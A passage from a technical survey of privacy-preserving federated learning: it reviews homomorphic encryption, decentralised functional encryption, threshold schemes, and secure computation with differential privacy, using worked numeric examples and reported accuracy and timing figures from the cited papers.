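The paper reports that Starlit's best score beat a baseline of 0.47, which came from SecureBoost with shallower trees. The comparison therefore shows only that deeper trees work better. Abadi and colleagues also trained an ordinary model on pooled data to measure the effect of the noise, but it had 30 trees, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the table. They expect encryption itself not to reduce accuracy, because SecureBoost performs the same calculations as the ordinary method. They did not compare Starlit with a model trained on Swift's data alone, which would have shown how much the banks' flags helped.

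### IBM: random trees under homomorphic encryption

IBM's entry won second prize for its white paper in the first phase of the US competition but does not appear among the final winners. Three of FedV's designers worked on the entry, but the team did not use functional encryption. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning over Vertically and Horizontally Partitioned Data* (Kadhe, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) lists FedV among the methods that would need changes to handle data split both vertically and horizontally. The team instead chose CKKS, which can both add and multiply encrypted numbers.

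Their model is a set of decision trees whose questions Swift picks at random. An ordinary tree can leak information through its shape. For example, if the first question is about the receiver's flag, Swift learns that flags are closely related to anomalies. A random tree's shape reveals nothing because it does not depend on the data. Only the leaves' answers depend on the data, since each leaf gives the more common label among the payments that reach it.

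Swift can work out the answer alone if a leaf depends only on its own features. Other leaves also depend on a bank's flag. One might cover payments in dollars, below 500,000, from accounts with no flag. The parties find its answer as follows:

1. Swift picks out the payments that meet the first two conditions. For each label, it counts how often each account appears, encrypts the account numbers and counts, and sends them to the banks. Padding hides how many accounts there are.
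2. Each bank compares the encrypted account numbers with its own unflagged accounts and adds up the counts that match, all without decrypting anything.
3. Each bank adds noise to its encrypted totals, and an aggregator combines the totals from all the banks.
4. The banks compare the two encrypted totals, one per label, and store the encrypted answer.

Suppose account 111 appears in two anomalous payments and account 222 in one, and only account 111 is unflagged. The bank then obtains an encrypted count of 2 for the anomalous label but cannot read it, because only Swift holds the private key. To classify a new payment, Swift sends the bank an encrypted account number and gets back the encrypted answer for the correct leaf. A vote across the trees then determines the classification.

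The noise has to hide the effect of any one account, which could appear in every payment. Kadhe and colleagues therefore cap the number of payments per account and discard the rest. With a cap of 15 and ε = 1, the noise in each bank's count would have an average magnitude of 15, enough to change the answer at a leaf that few payments reach. They train each tree on different payments so that the privacy losses do not add up. This works only if the cap applies to all the trees together, because one account's payments can be spread over several trees.

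Kadhe and colleagues measured only the cryptography, leaving out the machine learning and the noise. They used one bank, 800 leaves and a graphics processor. Training took 16 to 18 minutes when Swift and the bank had 100,000 accounts each, and 60 minutes when Swift had 400,000. Increasing the bank's accounts to two million added only a few minutes. Classifying a million payments took just under an hour, or about 300 a second. The paper gives no accuracy figures, so it does not test its claim that the system produces "high-utility models".

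The two systems protect the flags from different threats. In Starlit, the collector receives almost unaltered flags, whereas IBM's banks never send a flag to anyone. But IBM's aggregator receives each bank's totals encrypted under Swift's key, so if it colluded with Swift, the two could decrypt the totals, and only the noise would protect them. Both systems assume semi-honest participants.

### Platforms and pilots

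SecureBoost is available in FATE, an open-source platform from the Chinese bank WeBank. Abadi and colleagues used FATE's version for Starlit, which shows that outside researchers can run it on millions of records.

IBM's white paper on its platform, *IBM Federated Learning* (2020), lists functional encryption among relevant privacy techniques and says that it makes training much faster than homomorphic encryption does. This shows that IBM was interested in the method before publishing FedV, but not that any customer used it.

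Wu and colleagues found very few systems for vertically split data in real use. The best-known recent trials in banking tested other tasks, so they do not change this finding. In September 2025, Swift (2025) announced the results of experiments with 13 banks, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo. A jointly trained model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as models trained on one bank's data, but all ten million transactions were artificial, and Swift does not define "effective". Each bank trained the model locally, which suggests that the data was split by record. Swift mentions "privacy-enhancing technologies" without specifying whether they included encryption, secure computation or protected hardware. It planned to recruit more participants and then run a second phase with real transactions.

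Mastercard and IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, tested homomorphic encryption for a narrower purpose than training a model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Preventing Financial Fraud Across Different Jurisdictions with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes the test. An institution encrypts an account number and sends it abroad, where the recipient checks it against local risk scores. The Forum's online summary calls the project a pilot and says that the sender learns only whether the account is risky. This kind of private lookup needs far less computation than training and does not involve gradients.

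*Post Quantum Credit Scoring* (2026), a paper on the website of the Thai financial group SCBX, proposes a design closer to the example of the bank and the shop. Each data holder trains a neural network on its own records and sends encrypted updates to an aggregator. The system then computes an applicant's credit score using secure computation and homomorphic encryption. The cryptography protects both training and scoring, but unlike the bank and the shop, each participant can train on its own data.

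## Functional encryption without a trusted key authority, 2018 to 2026

FedV and SFedV rely on a key authority that every other participant must trust. *Decentralized Multi-Client Functional Encryption for Inner Product* (Chotard, Dufour Sans and colleagues, 2018) showed how the parties can make the keys themselves. Most systems built on this idea train models on data split by record, so they provide little evidence of how well it would work when each party holds different columns.

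### What a dishonest authority could do

The authority holds the master secret, so it can decrypt every ciphertext without a functional key. In the earlier inner-product example, the master secret was (3, 5) and the bank's ciphertext was g⁷, g²³ and g³⁶. The authority can raise g⁷ to the power 3 to get g²¹, the mask on the first entry. It can then divide g²³ by g²¹ to get g², which reveals that the bank's feature value for the first customer is 2.

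In FedV the parties send their ciphertexts only to the aggregator, so a dishonest authority would have to intercept them or collude with the aggregator. The authority could also give the aggregator a key for the list (0, 1), which would expose the shop's values. A thief who copied the master secret could do the same. FedV sets up its encryption only once, so the theft would expose the ciphertexts of every round.

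The parties could replace the authority with secure computation, but they might then have to exchange many messages each time the aggregator needed a key. Chotard and colleagues wanted each party to send only one message per key.

### Keys made by the parties

In the 2015 scheme, a single sender draws a random number r and uses it to mask the whole list. Separate organisations cannot agree on a fresh r each time without contacting each other. Chotard and colleagues therefore replace gʳ with H(tag), a hash of the tag that every party can compute alone. Party i has its own secret sᵢ and encrypts the number xᵢ as

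cᵢ = g^(xᵢ) · H(tag)^(sᵢ).

The functional key for a list y is k = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … . The aggregator raises the i-th ciphertext to the power yᵢ, multiplies the results and divides by H(tag)ᵏ. The masks cancel, leaving g^⟨x,y⟩.

FedV's first decryption, which adds the parties' values to get each prediction error, is an example. The bank's secret is 3 and the shop's is 5, so the key for (1, 1) is 8. Each party may use a tag only once, so each record needs its own tag, such as the round number followed by the record's position. The table gives the exponents of g, though in practice nobody knows the exponents of the hashed tags.

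| | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed tag | 7 | 9 |
| Bank's ciphertext | 4 + 3·7 = 25 | 6 + 3·9 = 33 |
| Shop's ciphertext | −3 + 5·7 = 32 | −4 + 5·9 = 41 |
| Both ciphertexts multiplied | 57 | 74 |
| After removing the mask | 57 − 8·7 = 1 | 74 − 8·9 = 2 |

If the aggregator added the bank's ciphertext for record 1 to the shop's for record 2, it would get 25 + 41 = 66. The hidden values add to 0, but removing either mask leaves 10 or −6. With secrets of realistic size, the leftover mask makes the result look random, so the aggregator learns nothing from it.

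Tags restrict which ciphertexts can be combined, but not how often the aggregator can use a key. The key 8 works for both records and would work in every later round. Chotard and colleagues note that new keys can also decrypt totals of old data. Tags alone therefore do not prevent the key reuse across batches that Chen and colleagues criticised in FedV.

The scheme also depends on the parties never repeating a tag. If the bank encrypted 4 and 6 under the same tag, both would have the same mask, and dividing one ciphertext by the other would reveal their difference, 2. *Multi-Client Functional Encryption with Repetition for Inner Product* (Chotard, Dufour Sans and colleagues, 2018), a second paper by the same group, addresses repeated tags.

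So far, someone still has to add up the key. The bank cannot send its 3 to the aggregator, because the aggregator could then unmask all the bank's ciphertexts. Instead, the parties agree during setup on further secrets that cancel when added. The bank might send 3 + 40 = 43 and the shop 5 − 40 = −35, which add to 8. The masks, here 40 and −40, change with the requested list, so the aggregator cannot combine pieces of keys for different functions. In the real scheme, the key stays in an exponent and is too large to find by searching, but the aggregator can use a pairing to decrypt without extracting it.

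The aggregator can get a key only if every party contributes. Each party sees the requested list first, so the shop can refuse to contribute to a key for (0, 1). The parties need to communicate with each other only during setup. The security proof covers an adversary that controls some of the parties, if it chose them before the protocol began. The proof relies on the DDH assumption in both groups the pairing uses, and treats the hash as a random function. Each encrypted number takes one group element, and decryption time grows in proportion to the number of parties.

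The usual limits of inner-product schemes remain, including the risk from collusion with the aggregator and the need for small results. *Decentralizing Inner-Product Functional Encryption* (Abdalla, Benhamouda and colleagues, 2019) later gave a general way to convert suitable schemes with a key authority into schemes without one.

### Encrypting model updates

When data is split by record, the aggregator needs only a weighted average of the organisations' model updates. For each model parameter, this average is an inner product with one entry per organisation. The list y of averaging weights can stay the same from round to round, so decentralised keys suit the task well.

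Several federated learning systems use functional encryption without a trusted key authority. In *DeTrust-FL*, the parties agree on who takes part in each round before they produce their pieces of the key. *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning via Functional Encryption* (2023) sets up a new instance of the encryption scheme for each subset of users. *Lightweight and Dynamic Privacy Preserving Federated Learning* lets participants join and leave. *EncCluster* (2024) groups similar model weights before encryption to reduce the work.

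All of these systems hide each participant's update, but an aggregator that decrypts the average sees the joint model after every round. The 2025 systems address other problems, such as participants who cheat, drop out or want their data removed.

### VFEFL: detecting malformed messages

Encryption makes cheating easier to hide, because the server cannot inspect a harmful model uploaded by a client (a participant in the training). A client can also send a malformed ciphertext or piece of a key, which ruins the decryption for everyone. *VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs, which let the server check that a statement about hidden numbers is true without revealing the numbers.

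Each client first publishes a commitment to its secret, a value that fixes the secret without revealing it. It then attaches one proof to its encrypted model and another to its piece of the functional key. The two proofs are meant to show that the client used the committed secret for both. If a proof fails, the server can identify the client that sent it and requests a replacement.

The proofs also enforce a rule against harmful updates. The server trains a baseline model W₀ on a small dataset that it knows to be clean. Client i's model Wᵢ then gets the weight

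yᵢ = max(0, ⟨Wᵢ, W₀⟩ / ⟨Wᵢ, Wᵢ⟩).

Suppose the baseline is (1, 2). An attacker who submits (10, 20) to dominate the average gets a weight of 50/500 = 0.1, which scales the model down to (1, 2). An attacker who submits (−1, −2) gets a weight of 0. Each client calculates its own weight and proves that the calculation is correct. The server combines the weighted models and rescales the result to the length of the baseline.

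VFEFL needs no key authority or second server, but it requires at least two honest clients and a semi-honest server with a clean dataset. The server also learns every client's weight yᵢ, which depends on the length and direction of the hidden model. Cai and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that existing attacks cannot reconstruct a model from so little information.

In tests of VFEFL on three image collections, with up to 20% of clients malicious, the joint model stayed accurate. When the attackers submitted random models, its accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. The evidence that VFEFL resists attackers comes from these experiments, because its theoretical guarantee is much weaker. The guarantee limits the distance between the trained model and the best possible one to twice the length of the best model's weight vector, and a model with every weight set to zero would meet that limit.

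The cryptography takes far longer than the training. Cai and colleagues timed one round on MNIST on a laptop:

| Step | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Training the local model | Client | 99 s |
| Hashing the tags | Client | 129 s |
| Encrypting the model and proving it correct | Client | 88 s |
| Making and proving the piece of the key | Client | 0.2 s |
| Uploading | Client | 12 s |
| Checking the ciphertexts | Server | 594 s |
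| Checking the pieces of the key | Server | 2 s |
| Decrypting and combining the models | Server | 1,015 s |

These steps take about 32 minutes in total, of which ordinary training takes 5%. Cai and colleagues say the hashing is needed only once, which would bring later rounds down to 30 minutes. They call this acceptable. They report communication as upload time, not as the amount of data sent.

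### Threshold schemes: missing clients and missing aggregators

VFEFL can identify a client that sends a bad piece of a key, but it cannot finish the round without a good one. A client that loses its connection would also stop the round. *Flexible Threshold Multi-client Functional Encryption for Inner Product in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Han and Chen, October 2025) presents a scheme that needs only a minimum number of clients. Earlier schemes of this kind fixed that minimum during setup, but in this one the clients can choose a new minimum each time they encrypt.

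The aggregator tells the clients which of them are taking part and which function it will compute. Each participating client returns a piece of the key. To enforce a minimum number of participants, the clients also build a polynomial with one root for each absent client, so its degree equals the number of absences. With 20 clients and a minimum of 10, they multiply this polynomial by x¹⁰. The public parameters only allow polynomials up to degree 20. Decryption can therefore work with 10 absences, which give degree 20, but fails with 11, which give degree 21.

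A trusted authority creates these public parameters from a secret number. The clients choose their own encryption secrets, so this authority cannot read their data, although FedV's could. But the limit on the degree holds only if nobody knows the secret number, so the clients must trust the authority not to keep or share it.

The scheme's decryption is slow. With 20 clients and a minimum of ten, it took 7.6 seconds, compared with 0.39 seconds for encryption and 0.83 seconds for making the pieces of the key. Zhang and colleagues measured decryption times of 0.02 and 0.94 seconds for two earlier schemes. These times are for one number per client, so the new scheme would take about two hours to decrypt a model with 1,000 weights. VFEFL decrypted 1,000 weights in 13 seconds, though on different hardware and software. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model or measure communication, so the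 scheme's value for federated learning is unproven.

A client's absence also matters less when data is split by record, because the average just covers fewer rows. If the shop is absent in vertical training, every prediction lacks its columns. A threshold scheme could still decrypt a total, but that total would be wrong, as with FedV's drop-outs.

In VTSAFL, published in November 2025, Wang and colleagues apply the threshold to the aggregators instead. A single aggregator sees the joint model after each round and can falsify it, and training stops if that aggregator fails. VTSAFL splits the functional key among several aggregators, each of which can decrypt only partially. The clients combine the partial results, so no single aggregator can see the model. Each partial result comes with a proof that the aggregator used its true share of the key, and the clients discard any result whose proof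 fails.

With a threshold of three out of five, for instance, training can continue if two aggregators fail, and any two that collude still cannot decrypt the model. But VTSAFL has a master secret key, so unlike the 2018 scheme it still requires trust in whoever creates the keys. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues matched the accuracy of existing work while cutting total training time by more than 40% and communication by up to 50%. Part of the saving comes from keys and partial results whose size does not grow with the number of clients.

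### EFU: removing a client's data

European and Californian privacy laws give people a right to have their data deleted, and this may extend to the data's influence on a trained model. In ordinary federated learning, the server can see which client is trying to remove data and can leave out that client's update. *EFU* (Mohammadi, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2025) uses decentralised functional encryption to prevent this.

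The client does the removal itself by training the model to do worse on the records it wants forgotten. To make the change harder to notice, it also trains on slightly altered copies of those records, which keeps the model's behaviour on other data stable, and penalises changes to weights that matter little for the removal. It then encrypts the update like any other. The clients make keys only for the agreed sum over all their updates, so the server cannot drop one update and decrypt the rest.

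EFU reduces encryption work by using the grouping method from *EncCluster*. Each client sorts its weights into groups of similar values and encrypts one average per group. With 100 groups, it encrypts 100 numbers even if the model has a million weights. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the remaining overhead for clients as minimal. Each client also sends a list showing which weight belongs to which group. The server needs to read this list to rebuild the update, so the encryption does not hide it.

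EFU has no key authority, but it relies on the clients to create keys, encrypt and remove data correctly. The server is assumed to be semi-honest, except that it may try to identify or ignore removal requests. Removal is "enforced" only in a narrow sense, because the server could still discard a whole round or keep an old copy of the model.

On three datasets and two types of neural network, accuracy on the forgotten data fell almost to the level of guessing, while the model otherwise performed about as well as one retrained from scratch. Accuracy that low is the desired result when a whole category of data is forgotten, but it may be too low for single records, because a model that had never seen a record would often still classify it correctly.

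### No published test on vertically split data

VFEFL, VTSAFL, EFU and the scheme by Zhang and colleagues are all designed to encrypt model updates from clients that hold complete rows. None of the four has been shown to work on vertically split data.

FedV's designers describe their method as compatible with decentralised encryption, but nobody appears to have published a test of this. The nearest work concerns record matching, the step before training. *Multi-client Functional Encryption for Set Intersection with Non-monotonic Access Structures* (2024) presents a way to find the elements that several encrypted sets share, which is the operation that matching requires.

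The 2018 scheme fits the half of FedV that adds the parties' values for each record well. This sum always uses a list of ones, so the parties could make its key once and reuse it. The gradient is harder, because the aggregator needs a key for the list of prediction errors, which changes with every batch. The shop encrypts its own columns, so without an authority it would have to make this key itself and would therefore see the errors.

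With yes-or-no outcomes, the errors would reveal the labels to the shop, which can match each record to a customer. The key authority sees the same errors but not the customers' identities. Simply handing its job to the parties would protect the shop's features but expose the bank's labels.

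## Secure computation combined with differential privacy, 2025 to 2026

If several servers hold the prediction errors only as secret shares, they can compute the gradient without any party or key authority seeing an error. The trained model may still reveal who was in the training data, so the protocols that Jin and colleagues at Visa published in 2026 also add noise before anything leaves the servers. To reduce overhead, the parties run their own neural networks without secure computation, and the servers protect only the global model that combines the results.

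### Three servers with two pieces each

SecureML's two servers needed fresh multiplication triples. Three servers can multiply without triples by using replicated secret sharing. The hidden number is split into three pieces that add up to it, and each server gets a different two. Suppose the servers must multiply the shop's embedding for one customer, 3, by a secret model weight, 2, and arithmetic wraps round at 100. The pieces of 3 are 25, 40 and 38, and the pieces of 2 are 60, 15 and 27. Multiplying every piece of one number by every piece of the other gives nine products, and each server can compute three of them.

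| Server | Pieces of 3 | Pieces of 2 | Products it adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25, 40 | 60, 15 | 25·60 + 25·15 + 40·60 | 75 |
| 2 | 40, 38 | 15, 27 | 40·15 + 40·27 + 38·15 | 50 |
| 3 | 38, 25 | 27, 60 | 38·27 + 38·60 + 25·27 | 81 |

The results add up to 206, which wraps round to 6. Each server then masks its result with random numbers that cancel out across the three servers, and sends the masked result to one neighbour. Each server again holds two pieces, now of the product.

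Each server lacks one piece, so what it sees looks random. Two servers together have all three pieces, so the bank and the shop must find three organisations, no two of which will collude. Jin and colleagues also assume semi-honest participants and a single label holder. They point out that stronger building blocks would protect against a server that cheats. Even then, a party could send false embeddings.

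### Frozen local models and a secret shuffle

In the simplest of the three protocols, each party starts with a trained local model and leaves it unchanged. Training then goes as follows:

1. The servers jointly generate all the noise they will need, in shares, so that none of them knows it.
2. Each party runs all its records through its local model and sends the servers their pieces of the embeddings. The label holder also shares the labels. Because the local models never change, the parties do this only once.
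3. At the start of each epoch, or pass over the data, the servers shuffle the rows into an order that none of them knows and cut them into batches.
4. For each batch, the servers compute the predictions and each record's gradient for the global model, all on shares.
5. They shorten any gradient that is longer than a limit γ, which is known as clipping.
6. They add up the clipped gradients, add the noise, divide by the batch size and update the weights.
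7. After the last epoch, they combine their pieces of the weights and release the model.

Clipping replaces a record's gradient g with

g / max(1, ‖g‖/γ),

where ‖g‖ is its length. In the running example, the bank's features are (2, 1), the shop's are (3, 4) and the errors are 1 and 2. Leaving out the scaling factor, the two records' gradients are (2, 3) and (2, 8), with lengths of 3.6 and 8.2. With γ = 1.2, the value used in most of the tests, they shrink to (0.67, 1.00) and (0.29, 1.16). The sum is (0.96, 2.16) instead of (4, 11). Adding or removing one record can now change the sum by at most 1.2, so the servers know how much noise will hide it. The price is some distortion, because the customer with the larger error no longer has more influence than the other.

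The shuffle reduces the noise needed for a given ε, because someone who doesn't know whether a customer was in a batch learns less about that customer from the batch's gradient. With vertically split data, the parties cannot get this benefit by drawing a random batch themselves, because they must all use the same rows and so would each know which customers were in it. The servers can shuffle the shares instead. Two servers at a time apply a random order that the third doesn't know, and after every pair has had a turn, nobody knows the final order.

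The ε that Jin and colleagues report for this protocol may be inaccurate. Their calculation treats each batch as a fresh random draw, but after a shuffle every record appears exactly once per epoch. The batches therefore depend on each other, and the true ε may be higher. However, the calculation may also overstate ε, because it counts a privacy loss for every noisy gradient although the servers release only the final model.

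### Noise that partly cancels

Shuffling a large table every epoch takes time. A second protocol keeps the rows in a fixed, public order and reduces the damage from noise in a different way.

The final weights depend on the running total of the gradients. If the servers add independent noise with variance 1 at each step, the total after three steps contains noise with variance 3. Suppose they instead draw independent numbers z₁, z₂ and z₃ and add

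n₁ = z₁, n₂ = z₂ − ½n₁, n₃ = z₃ − ½n₂.

Each step now subtracts half of the noise added at the step before. The noise in the total is ¾z₁ + ½z₂ + z₃, with variance 1.81. This noise gives less protection, so the servers must draw each z with variance 1.25 instead of 1. That raises the variance of the total to 2.27, still about a quarter less than with independent noise.

The general method is called matrix factorisation. Let G be the list of gradients, A the matrix that turns them into running totals, and Z the independent noise. The servers split A into a product BC and use

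B(CG + Z) = A(G + C⁻¹Z).

They therefore add C⁻¹Z to the gradients. In the example, C has ones on its diagonal and ½ just below it, while the Visa protocol uses enough diagonals to cover a whole epoch. Because C is public, each server can apply C⁻¹ to its own shares of the noise without sending any messages.

### Updating the local models from noisy totals

Firms may also want to improve their local models during training. The per-record gradients they need for this become useless once the noise is strong enough to protect them, and running the local models on the servers would be very expensive. A third protocol has the parties estimate the gradients from a noisy total:

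1. At every step, each party shares its current embeddings. It also picks a layer of its local model, computes how each embedding would change with each weight in that layer, and shares the result.
2. The servers multiply these figures by the derivatives of the loss, which gives each record's gradient for the chosen layer.
3. They clip it together with the record's gradient for the global model, add up the batch and add correlated noise.
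4. They send each party the noisy total for its own layer.
5. The party estimates the gradient for each embedding and uses the estimates to update its local model.

The estimate comes from solving

g̃ = (1/B)·(Hv + noise),

where g̃ is the noisy total, B the batch size, H the figures that the party worked out in the first step, and v the unknown gradients. Jin and colleagues use ridge regression, which favours small values of v when the noise makes an exact solution unreliable. A batch of 128 records with embeddings of 1,000 numbers has 128,000 unknowns, so the chosen layer should have at least as many weights.

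The batch attack by Liu and colleagues solves the same kind of equation to recover labels. In the earlier example, the shop's two totals were −1.6 and −1, and solving the equation gave the true errors, 0.4 and −0.7. If the servers had added noise of −0.5 and 0.5, the shop would have seen −2.1 and −0.5, and solving the equation would have given −1.1 and 0.3, both with the wrong sign. Such estimates are inaccurate for any one customer but can still be somewhat useful for training.

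Differential privacy does not rule out recovering labels from the noisy totals at the larger values of ε that Jin and colleagues tested. At ε = 8, one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e⁸, or almost 3,000. Because later processing cannot weaken differential privacy, Jin and colleagues conclude that the parties cannot recover the labels, but they did not test a label inference attack.

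### Accuracy on photographs and letters

The tests used CIFAR-10 photographs and EMNIST handwritten letters. Each of two parties held part of every image and its own ResNet-18 network, and the global model was a single layer. The table gives accuracy after 20 epochs with networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large public photograph collection. With momentum, each update also includes part of the previous ones. Without protection, accuracy was 90.01% on CIFAR-10 and 94.12% on EMNIST.

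| Protocol | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | EMNIST, ε = 1 | EMNIST, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret shuffle | 69.38% | 73.69% | 73.96% | 78.94% |
| Correlated noise, no momentum | 69.25% | 71.22% | 73.62% | 75.03% |
| Correlated noise, momentum | 51.74% | 70.27% | 73.44% | 81.99% |
| Local models updated, no momentum | 69.63% | 71.53% | 74.09% | 75.25% |
| Local models updated, momentum | 54.41% | 71.01% | 74.04% | 82.18% |

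Noise probably explains only part of the 16-point loss in accuracy at ε = 8. Raising ε to 10, which weakens the noise, improved the shuffling protocol's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.07 percentage points. The shuffling protocol also kept both local networks frozen, whereas the unprotected version trained them in full, so much of the loss is likely to come from freezing them.

The data used for the earlier training mattered more than ε did. The shuffling protocol reached 81.19% at ε = 1 and 81.67% at ε = 8 when the local networks had been trained on CIFAR-100, whose photographs closely resemble those in CIFAR-10. A bank and a shop may not find public data that resembles their customers' records as closely.

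Updating the local models raised accuracy in every setting, but usually by less than one percentage point. Momentum had a much larger effect, which helped in some settings and hurt in others. An organisation that trained on its private data with and without momentum and kept the better result would incur extra privacy loss that the stated ε does not include.

Longer training doesn't always improve accuracy, because keeping the same total ε over more steps requires more noise at each step. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, accuracy had fallen to 72.89% with the shuffling protocol but risen to 74.25% with correlated noise without momentum. At ε = 1, it had fallen with both methods, to 63.71% and 65.14% respectively.

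Jin and colleagues also tested a simpler approach, in which each party must add separate noise to each of its embeddings before sending it. After 100 epochs, accuracy was only 23.97% at ε = 8 and 10.29% at ε = 1, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Other existing methods came much closer to the accuracy of the Visa protocols. After 20 epochs with a clipping limit of 2, the Visa protocols reached between 71.91% and 73.63% at ε = 8, compared with 71.68% for an earlier method called FedBCD. At ε = 1, FedBCD's 68.22% beat two of the three Visa protocols. The accuracy gain from secure computation over the best alternative is therefore small. The privacy assumptions differ, though, and Jin and colleagues treat these existing methods as variants of the approach in which each party adds its own noise.

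A further test showed how much accuracy a protocol can gain by assuming that batches are secret. The servers told the parties which records were in each randomly drawn batch, but the researchers set the noise as if nobody knew. Accuracy after 100 epochs rose to 84.46% at a stated ε of 4. That ε does not hold against the parties, because they know the batches, and the researchers use this version only for comparison.

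### Membership inference

To test output privacy, Jin and colleagues ran a membership inference attack on the CIFAR-10 models after 100 epochs, with ε = 8. The attacker, who can only query the model, learns how it behaves on images outside the training data, then uses a threshold to decide whether a given image was in that data. Half of the images used to test the attack had been in the training data.

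The attack had an AUC of 0.68 against the unprotected model and at most 0.52 against the protected ones. The AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random training image above a random new one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

This result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. The unprotected system trained two full networks, which can memorise far more than a single layer on top of frozen ones, and the comparison lacks a model with frozen networks and no noise. The result also covers only one attack. A stronger attack might do better, and the formal guarantee at ε = 8 is too weak to rule that out.

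### Time and traffic

The researchers ran the secure computation for one batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images on a single laptop thread and simulated a local and a long-distance network. The local network carried 1 gigabit per second with a delay of 1 millisecond, and the long-distance network carried 200 megabits per second with a delay of 20 milliseconds.

The last two columns below scale these figures up using 313 batches per epoch. Jin and colleagues report that shuffling adds about 97 seconds per epoch, and their timings differ by 0.31 seconds per batch, which implies about 313 batches, or 40,000 images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so perhaps they set the rest aside for validation. Using all 50,000 would take 391 batches and make the figures in those columns about 25% higher.

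| Protocol | Batch, local network | Batch, long distance | Data per batch | 20 epochs, local network | Data, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret shuffle | 14.88 s | 83.94 s | 474 MB | 26 hours | 3.0 TB |
| Correlated noise | 14.57 s | 82.60 s | 454 MB | 25 hours | 2.8 TB |
| Local models also updated | 132.8 s | 686.6 s | 6,221 MB | 9.6 days | 39 TB |

Updating the local models takes about nine times as long as using correlated noise alone and sends almost 14 times as much data. In these tests, the gain in accuracy hardly justifies the extra time and data. Over the long-distance network, 20 epochs would take about six days with shuffling and 50 days with local updates.

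These figures are for a small global model, which takes 1,000 numbers from each party and produces ten scores, so it has about 20,000 weights. Jin and colleagues say their design makes it possible to train networks such as ResNet-18, but the ResNet-18 networks stay outside the secure computation, and the parties at most train small additions to them. Halving the size of the embeddings roughly halved the shuffling protocol's running time, to 7.80 seconds per batch.

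The timings leave out the preparation, in which the servers generate the noise and other random values, so the total time would be longer. Twenty epochs need about 125 million noise values. More processor threads could make the protocols faster than the table shows. The accuracy figures come from separate runs without secure computation, so the paper's tests do not include a complete training run under full protection.

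Tjuawinata, Fraboni and colleagues (2025) also tried to speed up the local updates in *MUSE-VFL*. They started from a system that secret-shares the parties' embeddings and gradients. On four learning tasks, computing the local models' gradients took much longer than all the other steps together, so they added homomorphic encryption to let the parties complete this calculation themselves. Training ran 30–35% faster on a local network and 32–50% faster over a long distance. These gains are relative to their own secure-computation baseline, so they do not show how the system would compare with the Visa protocols.

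### When each party adds its own noise

Generating noise jointly adds a lot of overhead because no participant may know the noise. In *Communication Efficient Secure and Private Multi-Party Deep Learning* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), each party draws its own noise instead. The data is split by record, as when several banks each hold their own transactions. The parties do all the training on secret shares, without outside servers.

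At each step, every party adds its noise to its share of the clipped gradient. If the true total is 40 and two banks draw noise of 3 and −2, the noisy total is 41. The first bank can subtract its own 3 to get 38, but the second bank's noise still hides the true total.

The design tolerates collusion among all parties but one if each party adds enough noise to give the required ε on its own. The total then contains more noise than is needed to protect against an outsider. With ten parties, the standard deviation of the combined noise is about 3.2 times that of one party's noise. FEVERLESS avoided this build-up with its lottery, and the Visa servers avoid it by generating the noise jointly.

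The noise values also come from a discrete version of the bell curve, which takes only evenly spaced values. This avoids the uneven rounding of ordinary decimal arithmetic on a computer, which an attacker can exploit to undermine differential privacy. The sum of two discrete values does not follow exactly the same kind of distribution, so Das and colleagues had to prove that the difference weakens privacy only slightly. Their bound on the difference shrinks exponentially as the noise grows.

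For two parties, the protocol was 16 to 182 times faster than earlier ones and sent 56 to 794 times less data. The earlier approach sampled each noise value jointly, which the researchers consider too resource-intensive for training. This suggests that the preparation left out of the Visa timings could be substantial, although joint sampling should take fewer resources with three servers, two of them honest.

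The results do not apply directly to the bank and the shop. Das and colleagues use a privacy definition that assumes each record belongs to one party, while vertically split data spreads every record over several. Their analysis also relies on random batches, and with vertically split data these raise the problem that the Visa servers solve by shuffling.

### VAFL: one calculation instead of many steps

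Noisy training is slow partly because it takes thousands of steps. In *VAFL*, published in November 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues instead solve for the best weights directly, as Gascón and colleagues did in 2017. Each party passes its records through a frozen local network, and the parties jointly train only a single layer on top, as in two of the Visa protocols.

With two parties, the solution splits into one formula for each. Let F₁₁ and F₂₂ be each party's features multiplied by themselves, F₁₂ the mixed term, and L₁ and L₂ the features multiplied by the labels. For one feature each and no penalty on large weights, the formula for the bank is

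w₁ = L₁/(F₁₁ − F₁₂²/F₂₂) − (F₁₂/F₁₁)·L₂/(F₂₂ − F₁₂²/F₁₁).

In the running example, F₁₁ = 5, F₁₂ = 10, F₂₂ = 25, L₁ = 19 and L₂ = 46. The bank's weight is 19/1 − 2·46/5 = 0.6, and the matching formula for the shop gives 1.6, as in the earlier solution. For larger groups, VAFL adds one party at a time and updates the result.

An outside agent holds the decryption key to a Paillier scheme and helps with operations that the scheme does not support. To multiply an encrypted 3 by an encrypted 2, a party adds random masks, say 10 and 20, and sends the agent the encrypted 13 and 22. The agent decrypts them, multiplies them and returns 286 in encrypted form. The party then subtracts 3·20, 10·2 and 10·20 under encryption, which leaves an encrypted 6. For matrix inversion, the party first multiplies the matrix by a random matrix and corrects the result afterwards.

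Each party also multiplies its features by a secret orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects them, and undoes this when it receives its part of the model. The transformation hides the original columns but preserves lengths and angles, so anyone who sees the transformed table can still tell how similar two customers are. If a party has only one column, the transformation can only leave the values unchanged or reverse their signs.

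Huang and colleagues analyse two kinds of collusion. Parties that collude without the agent cannot read the ciphertexts, because they lack the key. If the agent joins them, the encryption protects nothing, and an honest party has to rely on its secret transformation. They show that many different tables fit the same transformed one, but like FedV's similar argument, this does not rule out a good estimate of the original, particularly if the attackers already know something about the customers. Huang and colleagues exclude label secrecy from their privacy goals, and VAFL adds no noise to limit what the finished model reveals.

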